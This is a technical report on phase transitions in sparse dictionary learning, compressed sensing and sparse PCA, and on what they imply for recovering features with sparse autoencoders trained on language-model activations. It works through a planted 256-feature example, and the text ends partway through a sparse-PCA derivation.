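# Phase transitions in sparse dictionary learning, and what they say about recovering features with sparse autoencoders

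## The problem: recovering hidden features from mixed samples

Dictionary learning is the task of finding unknown components such that each measurement in a set can be explained as a mixture of a few of them. Each measurement is a list of numbers, assumed to be a weighted sum of a few vectors from a much larger fixed set. This set is called the dictionary, and its vectors are called atoms or features. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the idea in 1996 to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex, and signal-processing engineers later adopted it.

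How well recovery works depends on the number of samples, the number of features relative to the size of each sample, and the number of features that each sample mixes. Statistical physicists have predicted that in very large problems, recovery starts working suddenly when these quantities cross certain thresholds. They call these sudden changes phase transitions.

These predictions are now also useful for studying language models. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that do a form of dictionary learning, on a model's internal activity and interpret the learned vectors as the concepts the model uses. Nobody can check this interpretation directly, because the true dictionary of a language model (if it has one) is unknown. Researchers can instead use cases with a known dictionary to learn when the interpretation is reasonable.

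### Superposition

A layer of a neural network with M units turns each input into M numbers, the activation vector. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, correspond to directions in this M-dimensional space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by a strength. A layer in superposition carries N features, with N larger than M. Since at most M directions can be mutually perpendicular, some must overlap, and reading along one of these also picks up part of the others it overlaps with. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder can read every feature back to within a stated tolerance, because otherwise any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

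The smallest example puts two features in one dimension. Feature 1 adds 1 to a single number and feature 2 subtracts 1. If only one is active, the sign of the number shows which. If both are active, they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is active. When each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p², which is about one input in a thousand for p = 1/32. So the overlap rarely causes errors as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

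*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that activations are sums of feature directions, and the second is that a linear map can recover the features' strengths. The recovery problem needs only the first claim, but even that has doubtful cases. Shi and colleagues describe representations of days, months and years that appear to lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which a single direction with a strength does not fit, though researchers still dispute the interpretation.

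### The generative model

Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, write the problem as one matrix equation:

$$Y = FX + W.$$

For a network's activations the four matrices have the following meaning.

- Y has M rows and P columns. Each column is one sample, for instance the activation vector at a chosen layer for one token (a word or piece of a word).
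- F, the dictionary, has M rows and N columns. Column i is the direction of feature i.
- X has N rows and P columns, most of them zeros. Column l lists how strongly each feature is active in sample l, and this list is the sample's code.
- W has the same shape as Y and holds whatever the N features leave out, whether random noise or structure that the model misses.

An analyst sees only Y and has to estimate both F and X.

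Four parameters control how hard recovery is. The aspect ratio α = M/N is the ratio of dimensions to features, and α below 1 means superposition. The sample ratio π = P/N is the number of samples per feature. The density ρ is the fraction of features active in a sample, and Δ is the variance of the noise in each coordinate. The thresholds are sharp in the proportional limit, where M, N and P grow to infinity while α, π and ρ stay fixed. The number of active features per sample, ρN, therefore grows too. Much of the other literature on sparse recovery keeps that number constant, so its results do not translate directly. At any finite size, a threshold appears as a steep slope rather than a jump.

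Any calculation also requires assumptions about how F and X are generated. Kabashima and colleagues draw every entry of F from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/N. Each entry of X is zero with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise Gaussian, and the noise is also Gaussian. They concede that these assumptions probably don't hold in any realistic problem, but defend them as a well-defined benchmark. A dictionary that an experimenter picks first and then uses to generate data is called a planted dictionary, and it lets the experimenter compare the estimate with the truth.

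### A running example

This report uses one planted dictionary as its test case throughout. It comes from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), which took the specification from an open problem in a research agenda on superposition. The dictionary has 256 features in 64 dimensions, and each feature's direction is a random vector scaled to length 1. In the simplest version, each feature is active independently with probability 1/32, an active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, and there is no noise.

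| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| M | dimension of a sample | 64 |
| N | number of true features | 256 |
| P | number of training samples | 262,144 |
| α = M/N | aspect ratio | 0.25 |
| π = P/N | samples per feature | 1,024 |
| ρ | fraction of features active | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| Δ | noise variance | 0 |

A sample mixes 8 features on average, and usually between 3 and 13. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√64 = 0.125 in absolute value, and these small overlaps add up. Suppose we estimate the strength of feature i by taking the dot product of the sample with that feature's direction. If active, the feature contributes its strength, between 1 and 2. The other 255 features contribute a random error with variance 255 × (1/32) × (7/3) × (1/64) ≈ 0.29, where 7/3 is the mean square of a strength uniform on [1, 2]. The standard deviation is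 about 0.54, so an inactive feature will quite often look half active, even with no noise and with the true directions known.

The strengths in the example are positive and never close to zero, whereas the physicists' model uses Gaussian strengths. The thresholds for Gaussian strengths are therefore a useful guide to the example but not exact for it.

### What the data cannot fix

For any invertible N × N matrix U, FU⁻¹ and UX have the same product as F and X, so without further assumptions the samples don't determine the dictionary. Sparsity removes nearly all of this ambiguity, because a generic U turns a sparse X into a dense one. If instead every feature were active in every sample with a mean-zero Gaussian strength, the samples would also be Gaussian. Their distribution would depend on F only through FFᵀ, so any rotation of the features among themselves would fit the data equally well.

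Even with sparsity, Y does not fully determine F and X. Swapping two columns of F together with the matching rows of X leaves Y unchanged, so the order of the features cannot be recovered. Flipping the sign of a column and of its row also leaves Y unchanged, and if strengths are as likely to be negative as positive, the correct sign cannot be determined from the data. The sign can be recovered when strengths are never negative, as in the running example, because a flip would make them negative. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes non-negative codes and proves uniqueness up to order alone. The length of a column is a matter of convention, usually set to 1, because one can always double a column and halve its strengths.

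Because the order and signs of the dictionary's columns are free, averaging over all dictionaries compatible with the data gives zero in every column, even though such averaging is normally the best way to minimise squared error. Both theory and experiments must therefore align the estimate with the true dictionary before comparing the two.

### A lower bound from counting

How many samples are enough? A crude answer comes from counting numbers. Suppose there is no noise. The P samples supply MP known numbers. The unknowns are the MN entries of F and the nonzero entries of X, of which there are about ρNP. The samples can fix the unknowns only if

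$$MP \ge MN + \rho NP.$$

Dividing by N² turns this into απ ≥ α + ρπ, and solving for π gives the bound that Kabashima and colleagues state:

$$\pi \ge \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \rho}.$$

The inequality is easier to read as P(M − ρN) ≥ MN. Each sample provides M numbers, and ρN of them are needed to determine its own feature strengths. The rest help determine the dictionary, which has MN entries. If ρN is as large as M, nothing is left for the dictionary and no amount of data is enough, so α must exceed ρ. This also follows more directly, because any M linearly independent directions can reproduce any vector in M dimensions. Once the true codes have M or more active features, a wrong dictionary can therefore fit every sample with codes just as sparse.

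In the running example, each sample has 64 numbers, and accounting for its 8 active coefficients leaves 56 to determine the dictionary's 64 × 256 = 16,384 entries. Recovery therefore needs at least 293 samples, or π ≈ 1.14. The training set of 262,144 is almost 900 times larger, so a shortage of data in this sense cannot explain a failure to recover the features. The bound becomes demanding only when α is close to ρ. With the same 256 features in 10 dimensions instead of 64, each sample would have 2 numbers left for the dictionary, and the minimum would rise to 1,280 samples.

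The bound is weak in several ways. It is a necessary condition, but meeting it does not guarantee recovery. It assumes every number is known to unlimited precision, which lets it ignore the information needed to specify which strengths are nonzero. At finite precision, specifying which 8 of 256 features are active takes about 49 bits per sample. With noise, exact recovery is impossible, so the question becomes how small the error can get.

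### Sparse autoencoders, and what counts as recovery

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. Given a sample y it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ey + b), \qquad \hat{y} = Dz + c.$$

The encoder multiplies the sample by a matrix E, adds a vector of biases b, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). The decoder then builds a reconstruction ŷ from the columns of D plus an offset c, which some versions omit. The hidden vector z is the SAE's estimate of the code, and the columns of D are its estimates of the columns of F. Whoever trains the SAE must choose the number of columns in D, since the true number N is unknown outside planted problems.

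Minimising reconstruction error alone does not favour sparse codes, so training encourages sparsity in one of two common ways. The first is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the entries of z to the squared error, where λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The columns of D must then have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D to compensate. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it biases strengths downwards. A top-k SAE instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the bias but imposes the same k on every sample, which is at best approximately right when the true number of active features varies, as it does in the running example.

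Shi and colleagues stress that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee recovery, because different dictionaries can account for the same data. With a planted dictionary, researchers can compare learned columns directly with the true ones, using the cosine of the angle between them. In a 2022 post, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture took the best cosine for each true feature and averaged over features. This score ignores the order of the columns, but one learned column can be the best match for two true features. Plascencia's stricter criterion requires every true feature to have its own learned column with a cosine of at least 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The matched-feature fraction is the share of true features with such a match, and full recovery means a fraction of 1.

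If a dictionary had 256 random columns in 64 dimensions, each true feature's best cosine similarity with a column would be around 0.35. A dictionary can therefore get a middling average score without recovering any features.

Recovering features involves the codes as well as the directions. Peng and colleagues also test the codes by checking whether some hidden unit, cut off at a suitable threshold, switches on for the same inputs as the true feature. They measure agreement with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses.

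### Three separate questions

Whether the data determine the dictionary depends on the information they contain, not on computing time. Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for noiseless data. They assume that no combination of up to 2K features, where K is the largest number active at once, comes close to cancelling out. Two different K-sparse codes for the same sample would differ by a combination that cancels out, so each sample has only one code. If the inputs also vary enough within every set of K features, any other dictionary of the same size and sparsity that fits all inputs is the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem concerns all possible inputs, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed. For random problems, the physicists' counterpart is the identifiability threshold, the value of π above which the best possible estimator succeeds.

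Data may determine a dictionary that is still very hard to find. Kabashima and colleagues use the non-rigorous replica method and related methods to compute a further threshold, at which approximate message passing, a fast iterative algorithm, begins to reach the best solution when it starts without information about the true dictionary. Where this algorithmic threshold is higher than the identifiability threshold, there is a hard region between the two in which the data determine the dictionary but the algorithm fails to find it.

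SAE training has limitations of its own. The encoder has to produce each code in a single pass, whereas message passing alternates between codes and dictionary many times. The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity but doesn't directly reward correct directions, and gradient descent may not reach the optimum even of that objective. Plascencia also distinguishes between recoverability in principle and what a trained SAE attains under a fixed protocol.

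The distinction matters most when an SAE fails. If the data do not determine the dictionary, recovering it takes more samples or a layer where fewer features are active at once. In the hard region, more samples may also help, but a better architecture probably will not if no fast algorithm does better than message passing. If message passing would have succeeded, the problem is in the encoder, the objective or the training run, and more data of the same sort may not help.

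## When the dictionary is known: thresholds for decoding a sparse sample

Suppose that the true dictionary F is available and only the codes are missing. Each sample is then a separate problem,

$$y = Fx + w,$$

with M known numbers in y, N unknown strengths in x, and noise w. Other samples no longer help, so the sample ratio π drops out and only α, ρ and Δ matter. Engineers call this compressed sensing, because it lets them record a signal with fewer measurements than the signal has entries, for instance in magnetic resonance imaging. The answer also limits dictionary learning, since no method that has to estimate F from data can decode a sample better than the best method that has F from the start.

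In the running example, if a decoder estimates a feature by a plain dot product with its direction, all the error comes from the other active features. A decoder with even a rough estimate of those features can subtract their contribution and take the dot product again. Approximate message passing (AMP) repeats this step many times.

### Message passing, line by line

Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, introduced the algorithm in the form used here. The entries of F have variance 1/N, as in the physicists' model, and the first estimate is x⁰ = 0, with no correction in the first pass. Pass t then consists of three lines:

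$$r^t = y - Fx^t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\langle \eta'(h^{t-1})\rangle\, r^{t-1}$$

$$h^t = x^t + \frac{1}{\alpha}F^\top r^t$$

$$x^{t+1} = \eta(h^t)$$

The first line computes the residual r, which is the part of the sample that the current estimate leaves unexplained, plus a correction term. The second line takes the dot product of the residual with every direction and adds the result to the current estimate. This gives h, a noisy version of the code in which every entry is nonzero. The factor 1/α appears because columns with entries of variance 1/N have a squared length of about α. With columns of length 1, as in the running example, the factor disappears from the second line but stays in the first.

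The third line applies the denoiser η to each entry of h separately. It pushes small entries towards zero, since most of them come from inactive features. Angle brackets in the first line denote an average over all N entries, and η′ is the slope of η.

The correction term cancels feedback from each coordinate's old residual to its new one. Coordinate μ of the residual enters h for feature i with weight F_{μi}/α, and the denoiser passes on a fraction η′ of it to the new estimate of feature i. Computing Fx in the next pass multiplies this contribution by F_{μi} again, so each feature returns η′F²_{μi}/α times the old residual to coordinate μ. Each of these factors is only about 1/N, but all N have the same sign and add up to ⟨η′⟩/α. The correction term therefore adds back ⟨η′⟩/α times the old residual. Physicists call the correction the Onsager term, after a similar one in the theory of magnets.

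Engineers had long used the same loop without the correction, calling it iterative thresholding. Donoho and colleagues report that even after careful tuning, it fails at densities where AMP succeeds. The correction adds almost no computation. In *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012) count about NM operations per pass and observe that the number of passes hardly depends on N.

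### State evolution

The correction also makes the algorithm predictable. Let E be the mean squared error of the current estimate, averaged over the N features. Substituting y = Fx + w into the second line, and leaving out the echo, shows that each entry of h is the true strength plus two disturbances. The noise w contributes a variance of Δ/α. Each of the other features contributes its own remaining error multiplied by a random overlap, and these contributions add up to E/α. In a large system their sum is Gaussian, so

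$$h_i = x_i + \sqrt{\tau}\,Z, \qquad \tau = \frac{\Delta + E}{\alpha},$$

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The whole high-dimensional problem has become N copies of a one-dimensional one, in which the decoder has to guess a single strength from a single noisy reading. The error after the next pass is the average error of the denoiser on that small problem:

$$E^{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\eta\left(x + \sqrt{\tau^t}\,Z\right) - x\right)^2\right].$$

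This recursion is state evolution.

The argument has a gap because it treats the errors as independent of F, but the estimate depends on F after the first pass. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (2010) isolates the difficulty by considering a fresh random matrix at every pass. The errors would then be independent of the matrix, and the recursion would hold with no correction term. With one fixed matrix, correlations build up, and the Onsager term cancels them in the limit of large size. Plain iterative thresholding has no such term, so state evolution does not describe it.

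In the running example the first estimate is zero, and τ starts at 0.29, the error variance of the plain dot product. Suppose the denoiser subtracts 1.35 standard deviations of the error from each entry of h and sets negative results to zero. State evolution predicts error standard deviations of 0.54, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.17 over the first four passes. After that the squared error roughly halves with each pass, and the estimate converges to the true code. This prediction is for very large systems, so with only 256 features, results for individual samples will vary around it.

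### Two denoisers

The denoiser in that calculation is soft thresholding. For codes of either sign, it moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount θ and sets entries with magnitude below θ to zero. For non-negative codes, it is max(h − θ, 0), which is a ReLU with a bias of −θ.

Soft thresholding makes AMP solve the L1 problem. At a fixed point of the loop, every active entry satisfies (Fᵀr)/α = ±θ with the sign of the entry, and every inactive entry satisfies |Fᵀr|/α ≤ θ. Let b = ⟨η′⟩/α be the coefficient of the correction. The first line then gives r(1 − b) = y − Fx, so Fᵀ(y − Fx) equals ±αθ(1 − b) on the active entries and is no larger than that elsewhere. For b below 1 these are the conditions for a minimum of

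$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Fx\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\theta(1-b).$$

Approximate message passing (AMP) finds the same code as L1-penalized decoding with a fixed dictionary.

The other denoiser is the posterior mean, the average strength given the reading h and the true distribution of strengths. No other function of h has a smaller mean squared error. For Gaussian strengths of variance 1 it is

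$$\eta(h) = \frac{h}{1+\tau}\;P(\text{active}\mid h),$$

where the probability comes from Bayes' rule with prior ρ. Take ρ = 1/32 and α = 0.25, so that τ starts at 0.125. A reading of 0.5 then becomes an estimate of 0.01, a reading of 1 becomes 0.24, and a reading of 1.5 becomes 1.29. Soft thresholding with θ = 0.5 would turn the same readings into 0, 0.5 and 1. The posterior mean comes close to a yes-or-no decision about whether the feature is active, and it leaves strong readings almost alone. Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from a strong reading as from a doubtful one.

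Soft thresholding needs only a threshold, but the posterior mean requires the density and the distribution of strengths, which an analyst of real data does not have. Krzakala and colleagues estimate the density, mean and variance from the sample itself, updating them after every pass. When the strengths are Gaussian, this procedure finds the correct mean and variance and succeeds in the same region as AMP with the true values. If the strengths are all +1 or −1 but the algorithm assumes they are Gaussian, L1 does better in a narrow range of parameters.

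### Three boundaries

Without noise, recovery is perfect when state evolution drives E to zero. How dense can the code be before this fails? For soft thresholding the answer has a short derivation. Suppose the error is already small, and write the threshold as z standard deviations of the effective noise. An active feature then has a squared error of (1 + z²)τ, where τ is the noise that remains and z²τ is the cost of subtracting the threshold. An inactive feature has an average squared error of κg(z)τ, with

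$$g(z) = (1+z^2)\,\Phi(-z) - z\,\varphi(z),$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The constant κ is 2 for signed codes, where noise of either sign can get past the threshold, and 1 for non-negative codes. Since τ = E/α, one pass multiplies the error by

$$\frac{\rho(1+z^2) + (1-\rho)\,\kappa g(z)}{\alpha}.$$

Recovery requires this factor to be below 1. Solving for ρ and choosing the best threshold gives the largest density that L1 can decode:

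$$\rho_{L1}(\alpha) = \max_{z\ge 0}\; \frac{\alpha - \kappa g(z)}{1 + z^2 - \kappa g(z)}.$$

David Donoho and colleagues derived this formula, with the number of active features per dimension in place of ρ. They also showed that the new error is a concave function of the old one, so if a small error shrinks, a large one does too, and the calculation near zero is enough to find the threshold. The formula doesn't depend on the distribution of the strengths, so L1 has the same limit whether they are Gaussian or constant. It agrees to numerical precision with a boundary that Donoho and Jared Tanner had proved for L1 minimisation by counting the faces of random polytopes, a method with no visible connection to message passing. In simulations with 1,000 features, AMP also changed from success to failure close to the predicted line.

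The same calculation comes out differently for the posterior mean. When the effective noise is tiny, active and inactive features are easy to tell apart, so inactive ones add almost nothing to the error and active ones add τ each. One pass multiplies the error by ρ/α, so a small error shrinks whenever α exceeds ρ, the information limit found earlier by counting equations.

However, AMP starts from a large error, and the posterior mean's error curve is not concave, so the error can stop shrinking before it reaches zero. This happens when there are too many weak active features, which look like inactive ones at intermediate noise. Recovery from the uninformed start requires the posterior mean's error to stay below ατ at every noise level along the way. For Gaussian strengths at α = 0.5, iterating the recursion numerically shows that this condition fails above ρ = 0.317. The condition is hardest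 to meet when the effective noise has a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a typical strength.

| Largest density that each decoder can handle, without noise | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | Active features out of 256 at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 |
| AMP with the posterior mean, Gaussian strengths | 0.317 | about 0.13 | about 32 |
| L1, non-negative codes | 0.279 | 0.091 | 23 |
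| L1, signed codes | 0.193 | 0.067 | 17 |

Gaussian strengths take both signs, so the Gaussian row should be compared with L1 for signed codes. At α = 0.25, AMP with the true prior can decode nearly twice the density that signed L1 can. In the phase diagram of *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), AMP with the true prior does better than L1 for all three strength distributions plotted, by a margin that depends on the distribution. Knowing only that strengths are non-negative raises the L1 limit at α = 0.25 by about a third.

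The running example is below every threshold in the table, and even a sample with 13 active features is below the lowest. Given the true dictionary, an iterative L1 decoder should recover most of its codes, though with 64 dimensions the transition is gradual and an occasional sample may fail. If a sparse autoencoder does badly on this data, the cause must be either in learning the directions or in its single-pass encoder.

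### The hard region

Decoding also has a hard region, between the information limit and the AMP limit. At ρ = 0.4, for Gaussian strengths, Krzakala and colleagues put the information limit at α = 0.4, the AMP limit at about 0.59 and the L1 limit at about 0.75. They ran AMP on signals with 15,000 entries at four values of α. The error levelled off well above zero at the two values below 0.59 and fell to zero at the two above it, in close agreement with state evolution. Matrices with Gaussian entries and matrices with entries of fixed size and random sign gave nearly the same curves, because the theory depends only on the mean and variance of the entries.

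The free entropy explains why AMP fails. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much posterior probability belongs to codes at a given squared distance D from the true one. AMP in effect climbs this curve, starting from large D. If α is above 0.59, the curve rises all the way to D = 0, and AMP reaches the true code. Between 0.4 and 0.59, the highest point is still at D = 0, but AMP stops at a lower peak at a larger distance. Similarly, a supercooled liquid stays liquid below its freezing point although the crystal is more stable. Below 0.4, the true code is no longer the highest point. L1 decoding has no second peak where it could get stuck. Its error rises continuously from zero as α falls below the L1 limit, so its failure comes from the penalty.

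Noise weakens the trap and eventually removes it. Krzakala and colleagues find that for Gaussian strengths of variance 1, the sudden transition vanishes at every density once the noise variance Δ exceeds about 0.00078. At a density of 0.4, each coordinate of the sample has a variance of about 0.4, so this much noise is only 0.2 per cent of the coordinate's variance. Above this noise level, AMP is as accurate as any decoder, although the best possible error may be large.

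Imperfect sparsity can also remove the hard region. *Compressed Sensing of Approximately-Sparse Signals* (2012) studies codes whose inactive entries are small Gaussian numbers with variance ε instead of exact zeros. The hard region survives for small ε and vanishes for larger ε. At a density of 0.1, *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) gives the threshold as ε = 0.00075. The hard region for decoding therefore exists only when noise and background activity are very low. If a network's activations exceed these levels but otherwise resemble the model, no algorithm would improve on AMP at the decoding step.

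In noiseless problems, AMP can also succeed where it would otherwise fail if we can choose the matrix. Krzakala and colleagues use a design called spatial coupling, which came from error-correcting codes. They divide the features and the measurements into blocks, and make the matrix entries large for some pairs of blocks and small or zero for others. The first block of features gets many more measurements than the rest, enough for AMP to decode it easily. Its measurements also overlap with those of the next block, so solving it reduces the interference there and lets AMP decode that block too. The solution then spreads through the remaining blocks like a crystal growing from a seed.

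In one demonstration the density was 0.4 and α was 0.5, inside the hard region for an ordinary random matrix. The signal had 40,000 entries in 15 blocks. The first block, the seed, had 0.7 measurements per entry and the others had 0.485, and AMP recovered the whole signal. With more blocks, the seed's extra measurements add less to the average, so the required α approaches the information limit, but AMP needs more passes. The design does not help L1, because L1 has no better state for a seed to spread.

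An engineer can use this because the matrix describes a measuring device that the engineer designs. In a neural network, F holds the directions of the features, which training has already fixed. An analyst can choose which layer to read but cannot rearrange the directions so that one group of features is easy to decode and helps decode its neighbours. Training might produce such a structure by accident, but nothing in the theory suggests that it would. For a network whose features resemble random directions, the AMP line is therefore the relevant limit, and no known fast method reaches the information limit.

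### Very sparse codes

A language model may have far more features than dimensions, with only a handful active on each token. The relevant corner of the diagram is then the one where α is close to zero. Let k = ρN be the number of active features. Donoho and colleagues show that the L1 limit there approaches k/M = 1/(2 ln(N/M)), for signed and non-negative codes alike, or

$$M \approx 2k\,\ln\frac{N}{M}.$$

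Because M exceeds k only by a logarithmic factor, replacing N/M by N/k changes the result only at lower order, and the required dimension scales as k log(N/k). The logarithm roughly reflects the information needed to identify the active features, which is about k log₂(N/k) bits when k is much smaller than N. The information limit M > k does not account for this.

For the running example's 8 active features out of 256, the approximation gives M ≈ 33. The full formula gives about 37 dimensions for signed codes and 31 for non-negative ones, so the 64 available are enough. Because of the logarithm, 64 dimensions can support many more than 256 features. With 8 active signed features, the full formula gives an L1 limit of about 3,000 features in total. These figures come from a theory of very large systems and are only rough at this size. They also assume random directions and features that are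 active independently.

In this regime, soft thresholding is hard to improve on without knowing the strengths. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) describes it as the best denoiser when the strengths are the worst possible for the decoder. A decoder that knows the distribution of strengths can still gain a constant factor if that distribution is more favourable.

### What is proved

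Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari proved state evolution in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*. Their proof covers random matrices with independent Gaussian entries and Lipschitz denoisers, which have bounded slope, such as soft thresholding. Under these conditions, state evolution predicts the error of AMP at each fixed pass exactly in the limit of large size. The geometry of polytopes gives an independent proof of the L1 limit.

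The replica method gives a formula for the error of the best possible decoder, and mathematicians have proved that formula for this problem. Jean Barbier and colleagues proved it for generalized linear models whose weights are independent real Gaussian numbers. In these models, each measurement is a possibly noisy function of a weighted sum of the unknowns, and compressed sensing is the case where the function just adds noise. *Phase retrieval in high dimensions*, by Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues, extended the proof to complex numbers and to some matrices with correlated entries. Its theorem for Gaussian matrices allows any distribution of strengths with a finite variance, as long as the strengths are independent.

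No one has proved that the hard region is hard for every fast algorithm, and Maillard and colleagues describe the optimality of message passing among polynomial-time methods as a conjecture. The theorems also concern random matrices, whereas a trained network's feature directions come from optimisation. Krzakala and colleagues argue that only the mean and variance of the entries matter, but their argument requires the entries to be independent. If a network's features have clusters of similar directions, the interference within a cluster is larger than E/α, and the boundaries in the table will be too optimistic for those features.

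## When there are only a few hidden factors: proved thresholds for low-rank estimation and sparse PCA

Theorems are much rarer when the dictionary is unknown. Most of them concern a simpler problem related to dictionary learning, in which a large noisy matrix contains one hidden factor or a small, fixed number of them.

### The spiked matrix

The simplest case hides a single vector x with n entries in a symmetric n × n matrix:

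$$Y = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,xx^\top + W.$$

The entries of W are Gaussian noise with variance Δ, and the task is to estimate x, which probabilists call the spike, from Y alone. Each entry of the signal is tiny compared with the noise, but the n² entries depend on only n unknowns. The factor 1/√n balances these two effects, so that estimation is neither trivial nor hopeless. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the entries of x are nonzero, and that these nonzero entries have mean square 1. The strength of the spike relative to the noise is then λ = ρ/√Δ.

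The obvious method is principal component analysis (PCA), which here means taking the eigenvector of Y with the largest eigenvalue. Dividing Y by √(nΔ) gives λvvᵀ plus a noise matrix G, where v is the unit vector along x, and the eigenvalues of G fill the interval from −2 to 2. An eigenvalue z of the sum outside this interval has to satisfy λvᵀ(z − G)⁻¹v = 1. For large n the factor multiplying λ approaches

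$$g(z) = \frac{z - \sqrt{z^2-4}}{2},$$

which is 1 at z = 2 and falls towards 0 as z grows. The equation therefore has a solution only if λ exceeds 1, and the solution is z = λ + 1/λ. A weaker spike produces no separate eigenvalue.

This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. The top eigenvector changes at the same point. Its squared cosine with v tends to 1 − 1/λ² above the threshold and to 0 at or below it (*Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, 2016). The cosine is about 0.87 at λ = 2 and reaches 0.95, the criterion for a matched feature in the running example, at λ ≈ 3.2.

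### One equation for the overlap

PCA relies only on the fact that xxᵀ has rank one. AMP can also use the distribution of the entries. Let a be the current estimate of x. Multiplying Y by a and dividing by √n gives, for each entry,

$$h_i = m\,x_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j W_{ij}a_j, \qquad m = \frac1n\sum_j x_j a_j.$$

The number m is the overlap between the estimate and the truth. It is 0 for an estimate that carries no information and ρ for a perfect one. The noise term has variance Δ times the mean square of a, and an Onsager correction like the one in decoding keeps it Gaussian. If a is a posterior mean, its mean square also equals m, because the error of a posterior mean is uncorrelated with the estimate. Dividing h by m then leaves

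$$\frac{h_i}{m} = x_i + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{m}}\;Z.$$

So the matrix problem again reduces to n copies of a scalar one. Here a better estimate helps because it lines up better with x and so picks up more of the signal. Let mmse(τ) be the smallest mean squared error with which anyone can estimate one entry of x from a reading with noise variance τ. The overlap after the next pass is ρ minus this error, and AMP stops changing when

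$$m = \rho - \mathrm{mmse}\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{m}\right).$$

For a dense Gaussian spike with ρ = 1, mmse(τ) = τ/(1 + τ), and the equation gives m = 1 − Δ = 1 − 1/λ². PCA achieves exactly this value, so knowing the distribution doesn't help in this case.

For any other distribution with mean zero, a very small overlap m makes the readings so noisy that the posterior mean is about ρ/τ times the reading. One pass then turns m into ρ²m/Δ = λ²m, so the overlap grows only if λ exceeds 1. AMP therefore starts to beat a random guess at the same signal strength as PCA. A nonzero mean changes this, because it gives AMP some overlap to start from.

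### The formula for the best possible estimator

The fixed-point equation may have several solutions, and AMP finds only one of them. To identify the one that describes the best possible estimator, the theory computes the mutual information I(x; Y), the amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about x. The replica formula for it is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}I(x;Y) = \min_{0\le m\le\rho}\left[\,I\!\left(x_1;\;x_1+\sqrt{\Delta/m}\,Z\right) + \frac{(\rho-m)^2}{4\Delta}\right].$$

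The first term is the information in a single scalar reading. Its derivative with respect to the signal-to-noise ratio m/Δ is half the scalar error, so setting the derivative of the whole bracket to zero recovers the fixed-point equation. The value of m at the lowest minimum is the overlap of the best estimator. AMP starts near m = 0 and stops at the first minimum it reaches, so a hard region exists whenever a lower minimum lies at a larger m.

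Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for rank one in *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (2016). Their proof uses spatial coupling, the design that let AMP decode inside the hard region, but only as a mathematical device. They show that a chain of smaller linked problems has the same mutual information per entry as the original problem in the limit, then analyse the chain. Marc Lelarge and Léo Miolane then proved the formula for any fixed number of factors in *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (2016). In their version, a small matrix of overlaps replaces the number m.

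### How sparsity opens a gap

Sparse PCA is the same problem with a small density ρ. In 2014, Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari studied spikes whose entries are 0 or 1. They proved that above a density of about 0.041, state evolution describes AMP exactly and AMP reaches the smallest possible error. They found no phase transition in that range.

In *Phase Transitions in Sparse PCA* (2015), Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová examined the densities that this proof left out and found a discontinuous transition with a hard region. In *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation* (2017), they located the density at which the hard region appears for three kinds of spike.

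| Nonzero entries of the spike | Hard region exists below |
|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | ρ ≈ 0.041 |
| +1 or −1 at random | ρ ≈ 0.096 |
| Gaussian | ρ ≈ 0.27 |

The running example's density of 0.031 is below all three values.

The jump is easiest to explain when ρ is very small. If entries are 0 or 1 and a reading has signal-to-noise ratio s = m/Δ, the log-odds in favour of 1 for an entry that is 1 are about s/2 − ln(1/ρ), plus a random part of size √s. The estimator treats nearly every entry as 0 when s is well below 2 ln(1/ρ), because the prior dominates, and identifies nearly every entry when s is well above it. The overlap therefore switches from almost 0 to almost ρ within a narrow range of s. Since s depends on the overlap, the system can be in either a low-overlap or a high-overlap state.

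The replica formula then shows which state is optimal. At m = 0 the bracket equals ρ²/(4Δ). At m = ρ it equals the entropy of one entry, which is about ρ ln(1/ρ). The informative state has the lower value when

$$\Delta < \frac{\rho}{4\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

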